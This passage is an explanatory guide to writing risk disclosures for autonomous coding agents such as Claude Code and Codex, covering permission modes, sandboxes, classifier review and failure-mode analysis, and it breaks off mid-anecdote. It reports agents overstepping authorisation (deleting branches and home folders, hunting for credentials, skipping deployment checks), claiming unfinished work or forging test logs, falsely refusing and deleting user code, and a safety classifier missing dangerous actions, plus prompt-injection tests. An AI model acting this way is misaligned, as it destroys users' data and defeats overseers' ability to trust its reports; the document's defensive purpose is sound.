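# Risk disclosures for AI systems that act on their own: what to write and how to check it

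## What a risk disclosure is for and what it has to contain

A risk disclosure is a statement by a system's maker about how the system can cause harm. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, calling outside services and changing files, often with little supervision. Their makers disclose risks in many forms, from technical reports to a line on a start-up screen. In each case, people outside the company need the maker's knowledge of the agent's failures to decide whether to use it, for what work and with which precautions.

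Some disclosures help with that decision much more than others. Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic. One notice in the product, which a programmer copied out in *Claude Code Security Warning*, reads "Claude can make mistakes" and advises users to review its responses. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is more specific. It describes a setting in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic gathered 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in employees' real sessions. In each, the agent was pursuing the employee's goal but went beyond what the employee had authorised, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. The classifier let through 17% of these actions, about nine in all. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger, such as a deletion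 or a force-push (which overwrites a project's shared history), but had mistaken an earlier remark by the user for consent. Anthropic also warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

An engineer about to point the agent at a live customer database can use all of that. It is hard to see what the same engineer could do with the first notice, true as it is. (The 17% belongs to a classifier running on the model Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since, so the figure is a better guide to how an entry should look than to the current product.)

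### Why an acting system needs more than a disclaimer

A chatbot's disclaimer can help because a person usually has to act on the text before it causes harm. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, notes that chatbots often cause harm when users act on what the model wrote, for instance by deploying malicious code, whereas an agent can cause the harm directly. An agent's command has already run by the time the user has anything to read. Leon Staufer, who led the survey, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that the consequences of a security flaw can be immediate in agents that operate a web browser, because they make purchases, fill in forms and use accounts.

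Some of these errors are easy to undo. If the agent spoils a source file in a folder under version control, the user can restore the earlier version. Posting a password to a public site or deleting files that have no backup is harder to undo, which is why the deletions in July 2026 involving OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol drew attention to what makers had disclosed beforehand.

How bad an agent's errors can get depends heavily on what it can reach. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) covers an early version of Codex, a coding agent that ran in a cloud container with no internet access. OpenAI warns that Codex can make mistakes such as writing buggy or insecure code, then lists mistakes that would become possible in other setups. With network access, the agent could accidentally destroy data in a remote database or send so many requests that they resembled an attack. On the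 user's own computer, it could destroy local data or misconfigure the machine. The model is the same in all these cases, so a disclosure that described only the model would leave out these differences in risk.

Having the user approve each action first is a weak safeguard for a disclosure to rely on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, in which Anthropic replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers may have been careless because they had no projects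 of their own at stake. Even with a generous allowance for both, the safeguard is weak.

### The basic terms

Definitions of "agent" vary. For their survey, Staufer and colleagues counted a system as an agent only if it works with little human oversight, breaks a high-level goal into steps, changes its environment through tools, and handles new or loosely specified tasks. In practice, they looked for at least three tool calls without human help and for write access to a computer.

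The model inside an agent only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives the model tools, runs the actions it requests and applies the permission rules. If the model requests a command that deletes a folder, the harness checks the request against the rules, runs or refuses it, and returns the result to the model. Anthropic states in its permissions documentation that written instructions shape what the model tries to do, but only the harness determines what Claude Code allows. Because the harness controls which actions run, the risks change when the same model is used in a different harness.

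A permission mode is a setting that controls which actions an agent may take without asking. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions instead, and since version 2.1.283 interactive terminal sessions start in this mode unless someone has chosen another. A third mode, bypassPermissions, removes nearly all checks.

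A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, programs and networks that the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes this technical limit from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. People confuse the two controls, which can leave them with less protection than they expect. For example, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before its file tools read or write outside the project folder, but asking doesn't enforce a boundary around the folder. Anthropic's security page for the product notes that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. A restriction at the operating-system level would prevent that.

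In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output to redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.

One case illustrates the remaining terms. When OpenAI gave early Codex an impossible task, such as modifying code that did not exist, it often reported that it had finished. The false report is a failure mode, a specific way a system can fail. The impossible task is the trigger, the condition that causes the failure or makes it more likely. OpenAI then trained the model on such situations, and the share of synthetic test cases in which it correctly admitted failure rose from 0.15 to 0.85. The remaining 0.15 of cases, in which it still did not, are residual risk, the risk left after a safeguard is applied. Residual risk becomes accepted residual risk once a named party decides to leave it in place and gives reasons.

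### Where disclosures appear and who reads them

The most formal kind of disclosure is the system card, a report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines system cards as descriptions of an AI system's properties and risk profile. It notes that the older term "model card" strictly refers to the model alone, though in practice developers mix the model and system levels. Disclosures for agents should keep them separate. Staufer complains that many developers document the language model but disclose little about the agent built on it. Only four of the 30 agents in the survey had their own system card.

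Product security pages are closer to daily use, and makers revise them as the product changes. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* labels both network access and the option that removes sandbox and approvals together as "Elevated Risk", and marks the latter as not recommended. The label appears next to the relevant setting, where a person configuring the tool will look.

Release notes list what changed between versions, and known-issue lists describe defects the maker has not yet fixed. Ordinary documentation can also include such notes. For example, Anthropic's page on permission modes has one about Monitor, a tool that runs shell commands. Before version 2.1.236, a user's rule allowing the whole tool stayed in force in auto mode, so its commands ran without classifier review. Users can check this against the version number on their own machine.

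Warnings in the product are the shortest and best-timed form of disclosure, but they reach fewer people than one might expect. The first time someone starts an interactive session with bypassPermissions enabled, Claude Code shows a dialog asking them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. The program exits if they decline. If they accept, it saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions. An organisation can also record the acceptance in its own settings, so an employee may never see the warning.

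These documents have at least three sorts of reader. A user choosing a permission mode has perhaps a minute and wants to know what the setting could do to their project. A company approving the tool has to decide which modes to permit, which systems to keep out of reach and what to log. OpenAI gives a similar list for security teams: what agents can access, when a human must approve, which systems they can interact with, and which records exist to explain their behaviour. The company also needs to know about changes before they take effect. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for smaller plans in August 2026, it left the mode optional on its Enterprise plan for a while so that administrators could review the change. Auditors and regulators must judge whether the maker's statements are true and whether users had fair warning, so they need the test and release records behind the text,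 most of which a user would never open.

A single document will not suit all of them. The dialog can be much shorter than the system card, provided that the two agree.

### Two tests for any statement

A disclosure is specific if evidence could show it false. It is useful if a reader could act differently because of it.

"Claude can make mistakes" fails the first test. A single mistake would confirm it, but no record of sessions could contradict it, because "can" is compatible with any error rate. The line on Anthropic's security page that no system is completely immune to all attacks fails for the same reason. A lawyer may want such sentences included, but they give a user no reason to choose one setting over another.

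Many statements pass only one of the two tests. OpenAI's 2025 addendum gives the model behind Codex a score of 0.98 on a standard test of whether it avoids producing threatening harassment. A rerun could contradict that number, so the claim is specific. But OpenAI writes that it does not intend the model for general chat, and the score doesn't help a programmer decide whether to connect Codex to a code repository. Usefulness depends on the reader, though, and the score might help a regulator interested in misuse. Other statements are useful but can't be checked. On its security page, OpenAI asks users to be cautious about enabling network access or web search, since prompt injection can lead the agent to follow untrusted instructions. This is somewhat useful because a user can respond by leaving both off, but the advice gives no rate, and no test result could contradict it.

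The same page has an entry that passes both. It covers DNS rebinding, in which a hostile website answers the first lookup of its name with a harmless public address and a later one with an address inside the user's network. OpenAI states that Codex checks the address before allowing a connection and blocks failed lookups and names that resolve to non-public addresses. It also states that the check reduces the risk without eliminating it, and that complete prevention would require connecting only to the address already checked. It therefore advises users who expect hostile DNS to control outgoing traffic at a lower layer too. An engineer can test the blocking claims and act on the advice.

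Neither test checks whether a statement is true. A false statement passes the first test if it is specific, but this isn't a flaw in the test, because someone can catch a specific error.

### The parts of a complete entry

An entry that passes both tests usually needs eight pieces of information.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Scope | Model and harness versions, permission mode, tools, network access |
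| Failure mode | The action, the thing it affects and the consequence |
| Trigger | The condition that causes the failure or makes it likelier |
| Measured frequency | Failures out of trials, and what counted as each; otherwise "not measured" |
| Severity | What someone loses, who loses it, and whether they can get it back |
| Safeguard | What blocks or limits the failure, how often it misses, and what the user can add |
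| Accepted remainder | What still gets through, who decided to leave it, and why |
| Evidence | The test record and release record behind the entry, with dates |

Real entries seldom fill every row, and a partial one can still be good. Anthropic's documentation of auto mode has an example. If a user tells the agent "don't push", meaning not to send code to the shared server, the classifier treats this as a reason to block. But it rereads the instruction from the conversation at every check instead of storing it as a rule, so the instruction can be lost if the harness compacts a long conversation to save space. The forbidden push could then go ahead, because the classifier allows pushes to the project's own repository by default. Anthropic's remedy is to write a deny rule, which does not depend on the conversation. This entry covers scope, failure mode, trigger and safeguard, but gives no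 frequency. The form should record the frequency as "not measured", because readers tend to assume that a missing number is low.

Frequency is also the part of an entry where readers can most easily mistake a judgement for a measurement. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, includes a sample risk register that scores impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. For a web research agent, it rates the likelihood of repeating personal data at 3 out of 5, because published attacks work on language models but nobody has shown them to succeed against agents of this type. Such a score is a reasonable way to rank risks before testing, but an entry should label it as an estimate so that readers don't confuse it with a measured result like "9 of 52" in the same column.

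Severity scores have a similar weakness unless each point on the scale is defined. When Anthropic graded flagged Claude Code sessions in 2026, it defined the points by example: 0 for a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. A scale for a system that acts before anyone reads its output should account for reversibility, as this one does.

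The details an entry needs depend on the risk. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposal for a standard inventory of an agent's components and permissions, covers 14 categories of risk and identifies the minimum fields a reviewer needs to notice that each one applies. For unsafe external actions, the reviewer needs to know the side effects of each tool and the points at which someone must give approval. For leaks from an agent's memory, the reviewer needs to know how long the memory persists, how sensitive its contents are, and what the arrangements are for retention and logging. Without those fields, an inventory could be completely accurate and still not alert the reviewer to the leak.

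A form can be complete even when the test behind it is poor. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations, lists as one of its limitations that developers may present a high completeness score as a sign of quality, when it measures only the adequacy of the documentation. Someone could fill in all eight rows from a test with ten easy cases, and readers would find out only if they opened the test record.

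## Fixing the scope: which version, which tools, which permissions

Scope comes first in an entry because the frequency, severity and safeguard below it all describe one setup. GPT-5.6's file deletions in July 2026 happened most often when Codex ran with full access, no sandbox and no automatic review of its actions, according to a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). In Codex's default sandbox, the same model could typically write only to the project's workspace. A disclosure headed "GPT-5.6" would give the same warning to users who ran Codex with full access and those who kept the default sandbox.

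A disclosure should cover a specific configuration: the model version, the harness version, the tools, the credentials the agent can reach, its network access, the permission mode, and the default settings. Credentials are easy to forget. By default, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read a project's .env file, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, and send those credentials to the service they belong to. Two users with identical settings can therefore face very different risks if one's file holds a key to a test database and the other's holds a key to the live one. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex instead makes stored secrets available only during setup and removes them before the agent starts work.

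### A scope table for one agent

The table below covers Claude Code in an interactive terminal session, with no sandbox and no permission rules added by the user. It is based on Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* as it stood in September 2026, together with the changes Anthropic had made to it by late November. "Protected files" hold a project's version history or the agent's own settings. "Critical folders" include the root of the disk, the user's home folder and the folder the agent is working in.

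| Mode | Reads without asking | Changes without asking | Reaches without asking | Asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Files in the working folder | Nothing | Nothing | Most file edits, shell commands and network requests |
| acceptEdits | As in Manual | Files in the working folder, including deletions | Nothing | Protected files, critical folders, paths outside the working folder, most other commands |
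| plan | As in Manual | No source files until the user approves a plan | What the classifier approves | The plan, and most commands if no classifier is available |
| auto | Nearly any file the user's account can open | Files in the working folder; beyond that, what the classifier approves | What the classifier approves | The first read outside the working folder, deletion of critical folders, and further actions after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total |
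| dontAsk | As in Manual | What the user approved in advance | What the user approved in advance | Nothing; it refuses instead |
| bypassPermissions | Anything the account can open | Anything the account can change, including protected files | Anything the machine can connect to | Deletion of critical folders, unless the user has turned that prompt off |

The name of the mode does not always show what the agent can do. If someone starts a terminal session with bypassPermissions available and then switches to plan mode, Claude Code does not enforce plan mode's block on edits. The model still has an instruction to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts goes through without a permission prompt. The scope therefore has to record how the session started as well as its current mode.

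The entries on critical folders also provide less protection than they seem to. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands and covers only rm and rmdir, the usual Unix commands for deleting files and folders. Other approved commands can delete the same folders. A sandbox gives stronger protection, but "sandbox on" is an incomplete description because Claude Code can, by default, retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox. In bypassPermissions mode, the retry needs no prompt. A separate strict setting turns the retry off.

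A disclosure should also give the settings that were in force, which may differ from the ones written in a file. Claude Code ignores auto mode and bypassPermissions when they are set in a project's settings file. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex normally ignores a newer-style permissions profile if any loaded configuration file contains even one older sandbox setting. An administrator could test a profile on a clean machine, then find that an old setting on an employee's laptop had overridden it.

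### Harms that became settings

OpenAI's 2025 system card covered Codex only in its cloud container. The container had a network connection while it downloaded the software for a task, but lost it before the model took control. OpenAI warned that the agent could do accidental damage without these limits, and that a prompt injection could lead it to leak the user's code, insert a backdoor, or delete every file on a computer. With the internet off, an attacker could plant instructions only in the repository, its dependencies or the environment the user had set up.

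OpenAI also built a prompt-injection test for this environment. Some of the planted instructions were to abandon the task, and others were to output "HACKED!" as the final answer. The model scored 0.98 for ignoring them. That is a good result for an agent in a sealed container, but it is weak evidence about an agent that reads live web pages, where attackers can plant instructions in many more places and stolen data has a way out.

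Users can now switch on the conditions that OpenAI described as hypothetical. According to its June 2026 documentation, versions of Codex that run on the user's own computer do so in a sandbox with network access off by default. One line in a configuration file turns it on, and commands then have unrestricted outbound access unless the user enables a separate filtering feature, also off by default. Cloud users can also allow network access, either fully or for a list of domains.

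Users can also remove the sandbox and the approval prompts together, which OpenAI calls "full access". Turning off the sandbox switches web search from a stored index of pages to live results by default, which increases exposure to planted instructions. OpenAI warns that even inside a container, if Codex runs with full access, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including the user's Codex credentials.

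These settings can also apply to tasks that run unattended. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, as of March 2026, describes scheduled tasks called automations, which inherit the user's default sandbox setting and run without approval prompts wherever the organisation's policy allows it. If someone left full access on after one difficult job, a nightly task could therefore change files and use the network without anyone approving it.

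The 2025 list is still a good model for a disclosure, but each entry should now name the setting that makes the harm possible, so that readers can check whether they have turned it on. OpenAI could write "if Codex had network access" because Codex users had no way to grant that access then, but they do now.

### What tools declare about themselves

Much of what an agent can do comes from tools its maker did not write. Many of these connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent use outside services such as a calendar or a database. The program that offers a tool can attach annotations, which are short machine-readable labels about the tool's side effects. It can label a tool "read-only" to indicate that the tool does not change anything, or "destructive" to indicate that the tool may delete or overwrite things rather than only add them.

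The harness can use these labels to decide when to stop and ask for approval. In Codex, a call to a tool with a destructive annotation always requires approval, even if the tool also has a read-only annotation. OpenAI says Codex can also ask for approval of other calls with advertised side effects, even when they involve no shell command or file change. These approvals matter because deleting a calendar or customer record through an outside service may never touch the user's disk, so a file sandbox would not prevent it.

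According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, users can send approval requests to a second agent instead of a person. That agent should block destructive actions that carry a significant risk of irreversible damage. A disclosure that says "approval required" should therefore state who or what gives the approval.

The protocol treats annotations as hints, and clients are supposed to distrust them unless they trust the program that supplied them. This is because whoever writes the tool also writes the annotation, and the protocol doesn't check that it is accurate. A developer might mark a tool read-only by mistake, or add a delete function later and forget to update the annotation. An attacker could mislabel a tool on purpose.

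Codex's rule for conflicting labels is sensible given this problem, because a false destructive label only causes an unnecessary prompt, while trusting a false read-only label could lead to data loss. But the rule offers little protection against a destructive tool that carries only the read-only label. Claude Code has a comparable label for tools that need the user's involvement. It also can only add a check, so in auto mode such a tool prompts the user even if a rule already allows it. Both designs rely on the tool's author to apply the label.

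A disclosure should give the version of each outside tool in its scope and state whether the AI system's maker tested the tool's side effects or merely copied its annotations. No maker can test every tool that users might connect. A maker that has tested only the built-in tools should limit the scope to those.

### How scope drifts after publication

A correct scope statement can become wrong without anyone editing it, for example when a general model name comes to refer to a newer model. Anthropic reports in its Claude Code changelog that it moved users' saved choice of Fable 5.1 to the general name "fable", immediately on Pro and Max plans, and on Team and Enterprise plans once the organisation allows it. If "fable" later refers to a newer model, a disclosure that gives only that name would appear to cover a model that nobody had tested for it, so the disclosure should give the full model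 identifier.

The model that acts as a safeguard can change too, and users are less likely to notice. By September 2026, auto mode's classifier ran by default on Sonnet 5, not the model that produced the 17% miss rate, and Anthropic could override that default from its servers. By November, Anthropic was gradually moving the review onto those servers, so two people with identical software could have different reviewers during the rollout. Users can check whether the server is set to review their session, but anyone publishing a miss rate still needs to name the classifier that produced it.

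Default permission modes can also change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced auto mode in March, described a default that required approval for every file write and shell command. By November, interactive terminal sessions generally started in auto mode. Before version 2.1.302, non-interactive Claude Code runs could also start in auto mode if they did not fetch feature flags, which are settings that Anthropic controls remotely. Turning off telemetry could cause this, so an administrator who turned it off for privacy might have changed the permission mode unintentionally.

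Sometimes a vendor removes a control. OpenAI still listed an approval policy called "untrusted" for Codex in June 2026, but retired it in version 0.149.0 on 20 August. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that the policy made Codex ask before every command that changed something, even when the sandbox already restricted that command. A company whose rules required that setting would have needed a replacement. Between March and June, OpenAI also replaced one of the two default mechanisms that enforce the sandbox on Linux, so an escape test from March would not show how well the June version prevented escapes.

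Claude Code's rules on deleting a home folder changed in two modes within about two months. In September, auto mode sent recognised deletion commands to the classifier, which could approve them. By November, Claude Code instead asked the user in the terminal and refused the command if no answer came within two minutes. In bypassPermissions mode, it always asked in September, but from version 2.1.311 users could turn the prompt off. By November, a disclosure written in September would have overstated the risk in auto mode and understated it in bypassPermissions mode.

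Automatic fallback can change the model in the middle of a task. The developer Sebastien Guillemot describes an example in his thread *Bad news* (2026), and Tom's Hardware relayed his account on 28 August 2026 in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. He writes that he had asked Claude Fable to build a system to clean up temporary files left by other agents, and told it that one of its scripts seemed too complicated. Fable then began an unrequested adversarial review of its design. The review triggered a safety classifier twice, and the session dropped from Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

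By Guillemot's account, Opus 4.8 identified the risk that a link inside the temporary folder could lead a deletion to data stored elsewhere. It wrote a script that was supposed to delete only temporary files, then tested the script by trying to delete his home folder, and the protection failed. Tom's Hardware reports that he lost 700 GB, including a week's work. Guillemot writes that many of the files were also on GitHub, and that he used Codex to piece together others from fragments on the disk.

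The press report says only that the fallback "may have contributed", and the evidence does not support a stronger claim. The deletion came after the switch, but nobody has shown that Fable would have tested the script more safely, and Fable started the review. The text of Guillemot's thread gives neither the permission mode nor the software version, so it is hard to tell which safeguards should have applied. If his account is accurate, though, a model he had not chosen deleted his files, and a disclosure that covered only Fable would have left that model out. Makers should therefore list every model the agent can fall back to and state which ones they tested.

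### The scope line and when it expires

All of this can fit into a few lines at the top of a disclosure. Here is one for an invented agent:

> This disclosure covers Agent X 4.2.0 in a Linux terminal. The agent runs on the X-Large build of 3 November 2026 but may fall back to X-Medium, which we have not tested. It runs in auto mode, the default, and X-Guard 2 reviews its actions. The sandbox is on, and the agent does not retry actions outside it. The agent has only the built-in file and shell tools. It can read keys stored in the project folder, and it can reach only one package registry over the network. We last checked these details on 24 November 2026.

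The maker still has to match this line to what it tested and what it shipped. For the reader, its main use is to show when the disclosure no longer applies. If they connect a new tool, add a more powerful key or open the network, they have left its scope, even though the text remains accurate for everyone else. Changes by the maker are different, because they can make the disclosure out of date for all its readers. It should expire when the maker:

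- changes the model behind a name, or the models the agent can fall back to;
- changes the model or the rules that review the agent's actions, including on its own servers;
- changes a default, since people who never chose a setting may now be using a different one;
- changes the permission checks, the sandbox or what a built-in tool can do.

It makes more sense for the maker to check each release against the list above, and renew the scope line if nothing on the list has changed, than to make the disclosure expire with every release. Automatic expiry would be simpler, but coding agents change so quickly that the disclosure would almost always be out of date, and readers would learn to ignore the notice. Anthropic's page on permission modes, for example, mentioned version 2.1.261 in September 2026 and version 2.1.311 in November.

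The line also needs a fixed review date, because people outside the company may not see changes on its servers. The date needs to be earlier for a safeguard that depends on an experimental feature than for one built entirely on stable features. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the company may change or remove "experimental" features, but "stable" ones should behave consistently over time.

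## Naming failure modes and the conditions that trigger them

Once the scope is settled, the maker knows which actions the agent can take and can list each action's failure modes, meaning the ways it could go wrong. The maker also needs to name the conditions that trigger each failure mode, so that readers can tell whether it concerns them.

### Starting from what the agent may do

The method is adapted from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers have used since the late 1940s, at first on military equipment. They list the ways each part of a machine could fail and trace how each failure would affect the whole machine. A valve that sticks open and a valve that sticks shut get separate entries because their effects differ. In most versions, engineers then score each failure for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect before it does damage.

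Nobody can divide a language model into parts with known ways of breaking, so for an agent it makes more sense to start from actions. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* starts by listing an agent's capabilities, which are the actions it can carry out on its own, such as running code, managing files or making payments. A list organised by tool would repeat some failures and lump others together, because several search tools do much the same thing, while a single connection to GitHub, a site that hosts code, can let an agent both read proposed changes and commit its own.

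For each action, the maker asks two questions. What would happen if the agent did this to the wrong object? And what would happen if it went further than the user had authorised? For a coding agent, the answers might begin like this:

| Action | Wrong object | Beyond what the user authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Delete files | Follows a link out of a test folder and empties a live one | Removes files the user never mentioned because they seemed to be in the way |
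| Edit files | Changes the live configuration instead of the test copy | Rewrites existing code when the user asked only for additions |
| Use a credential | Runs a test against the live database | Uses a key it found while looking for a way past an error |
| Send data out | Sends a key to the wrong service | Posts a private script on a public site to get help with it |
| Change shared work | Cancels a colleague's job that has a similar name | Skips a failed safety check in order to deploy |
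| Create cloud resources | Builds them in the company's live account | Orders a far larger database than the data needs |

The maker can then remove any answers that the agent's scope rules out. For example, an agent that can reach only a package registry can't post a script on a public site. Other answers need to be split. Deleting a file under version control and deleting the only copy of a file belong in separate entries because only the first is easy to undo.

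These questions find only harmful actions, so they miss cases where an agent does nothing but reports success, or refuses a legitimate task. To find those, the maker has to look at what agents have done.

### What incident logs add

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one entry, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and in another, an agent tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic has also published five examples adapted from the log.

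In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, and they can exist on the user's machine, on the shared server or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones. In another case, a user said "cancel my job" without naming it. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

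The other three began with a problem partway through a task. An agent that hit a login error searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. One that was trying to share a script for debugging wrote a command to post it on GitHub's snippet service, though the user might not have wanted it there. An agent whose deployment failed a preliminary check retried with an option that skipped it.

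A writer could probably have identified most of these failures from the table of actions, but not their triggers. For example, it would be hard to predict that typing "cancel my job" is risky. The log records the wording of the request and the state of the machine, which are the details another user would recognise. Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate what auto mode should block, so they don't show how common the failures or their triggers are.

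A log should also include attempts that did no harm. Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. A log of damage alone would have omitted the refused actions, which show equally well what the agent tends to try. Test transcripts also need to be checked for unauthorized actions, because the score may not reveal them. An agent can pass a coding test because its program works, even if it used a key without permission.

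Anthropic also gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Overeager action:** the agent understands the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve.
- **Honest mistake:** the agent misjudges how far the action reaches, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test one.
- **Prompt injection:** planted instructions redirect the agent.
- **Misaligned model:** the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic writes that it does not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

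It can be hard to tell from a log whether an agent was overeager or made an honest mistake. The agent that tried to cancel the job with the closest name may have been presumptuous, or wrong about whose job it was. The causes are still worth recording because they call for different precautions. Clearer limits in the request should help with overeager actions, and separate credentials for test systems should help with honest mistakes. Keeping untrusted web pages away from the agent reduces prompt injection. A user can do little about a misaligned model except restrict what it can reach, which also limits the damage from the other three causes.

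### Borrowing from published taxonomies

A single company's log contains only what its own staff ran into. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) draws on public reports instead. The researchers screened 68,816 academic papers and kept 185 that described relevant failures. They also collected 16,586 issues (public problem reports) from the GitHub pages of 13 code models and tools, including Claude Code. They filtered the issues by a vote of three language models, which left 789, and human annotators confirmed 547 of those as real safety failures. Al Hasan and Biswas derived 33 types of risk from the papers and issues, and an incident could count under several types.

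The most common type of incident was violating a user's explicit instruction or constraint (221 incidents), followed by destructive operations (134) and bypassing access controls (100). A maker working from the table of actions would find all three. The study is more useful for the failures that the table misses. In 86 incidents, the agent claimed without evidence to have done or investigated something. In 53, it also forged the evidence, such as a test log. In 89, it lost track of the state of the project or of limits set earlier in the session. There were also 12 false refusals. In one, an agent judged a developer's filter for offensive usernames to be offensive content and deleted the code, although the user had selected "No".

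Al Hasan and Biswas call the unsupported claims "deception", but they use the word to describe the output without implying intent. "Reports work it has not done" would be a better phrase for a disclosure because a reader can check it without knowing what the model intended.

The study describes 14 of the 33 types as entirely novel, but they are new mainly to the academic literature it collected, which ended in December 2025. For example, none of its 185 papers covered destructive operations, although developers already knew about them. The study cites a case in which an agent made by Replit deleted a live database. Ten of the papers dealt with copyright violations, which appeared in only one of the 547 incidents. A maker who built a list from academic papers alone would have missed destructive operations while covering copyright violations thoroughly.

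The counts should not go in an entry's frequency field. Bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the incidents, but they may also be among the most common things people ask agents to do, and nobody counted the sessions that went well. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that their figures are not failure rates for each task, but they still conclude that agents "rarely fail safely", which a collection of confirmed failures can't establish. They also left out six agent frameworks because the reports there mostly concerned the surrounding software, which probably makes failures in that software look rarer than they are.

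*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* builds its taxonomy from the top down. Every risk in its register must link an element of the system (a component, its design or a capability) to a recognised hazard, such as a data breach, through one of three kinds of failure: failure of the agent itself, manipulation from outside, or malfunction of a tool or resource. Its examples include an agent that overwhelms a database with inefficient or repeated queries, and a badly written tool that doesn't check a user's identity before a privileged action. Anthropic's four causes don't cover the second example, because all four concern what the agent decides to do. A maker who relied on them alone could overlook a tool that malfunctions even when the agent uses it correctly.

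The framework suggests keeping only risks that research or case studies support. This keeps a company's internal register manageable, but it is too strict for a disclosure about a new product, which has no case studies yet. For example, OpenAI's 2025 list of what Codex might do with network access described harms that no Codex user could have encountered yet. Such an entry can stay if the maker labels it "not observed".

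AgentDoG, a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, separates the source of a risk from the way it is realised. A malicious web page can lead an agent to leak a key or delete a folder, but a vague request or a bug in a tool can also lead it to delete that folder. If an entry is called "prompt injection", its reader learns the source but not what they could lose. An entry is clearer if it lists the action and its consequence under failure mode, and the source under trigger.

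### Writing the trigger

A trigger usually combines something the user controls, something the environment contains and something the model does. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an incident that has all three. A developer asked an agent to debug a service that was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's machine for credentials, took secrets from a settings file and put them in a command, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. The user controlled the request and the agent's access to the command line. The environment contained a readable file of secrets. The model looked for a credential on its own instead of asking for a test one.

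Writing the parts of an entry separately shows who can act on each. The developer could supply a test token with the request, and an administrator could move the secrets file out of reach. Only the model's maker can change how the model tends to respond to errors. If the entry said only "the agent may expose secrets while debugging", neither the developer nor the administrator would know where to start.

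The model's contribution to a failure is the hardest part to describe well. The most common contributing factor in the study, in 244 of the 547 incidents, is "instruction prioritization failure", meaning that the agent gave the user's constraint too little weight. This nearly repeats that the agent ignored the constraint. A better description is something an observer could see in a transcript, such as "retries with the check turned off". Public reports also rarely include a full record of the session. In a sample of 15 incidents, Al Hasan and Biswas attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it, but they call the result preliminary.

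A trigger is confirmed if someone has reproduced the failure with the condition present and seen it stop when they removed the condition, or if the logs and code show directly how the condition caused the failure. Otherwise it is suspected. The loss of Guillemot's home folder has two possible causes. According to Tom's Hardware, the test correctly identified the home folder as a dangerous target, but the clean-up step after the test reused the same variable name and so deleted the folder. Anyone with the script could confirm this by reading it. The other possible cause, the automatic switch to an older model, is only suspected, and confirming it would take repeated runs on both models.

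An agent's own explanation of a failure does not confirm the cause. In one incident from the study, an agent invented a project history to explain a crash, then wrote that it had tried to blame the user instead of admitting its error. Nobody had checked this apology against other evidence, and the same model had just given a false account of the same events.

Users can be wrong about the cause too. Commenters on Hacker News discussed a developer who had blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping out his unsaved changes. He later traced the loss to a tool he had built, which kept resetting the folder to match the copy on the server. This is a good reason to label every failure a user describes as a user report until somebody reproduces it.

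Some conditions are necessary for a failure. For example, an agent can delete branches on a server only if its login has permission to delete them. Other conditions only make the failure more likely, as full access apparently did for the home-directory deletions of July 2026. Readers choosing precautions need to know which kind a condition is, because removing a necessary condition prevents the failure, while removing the other kind leaves some risk. Writers can mark the difference by consistently using "only if" for necessary conditions and "more often when" for the others. Saying "more often when" requires a comparison of failure rates with and without the condition. Until the maker has that comparison, the writer should use "we suspect".

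### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for 11 repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. The developer had told Claude Code to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten repairs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the mirror.

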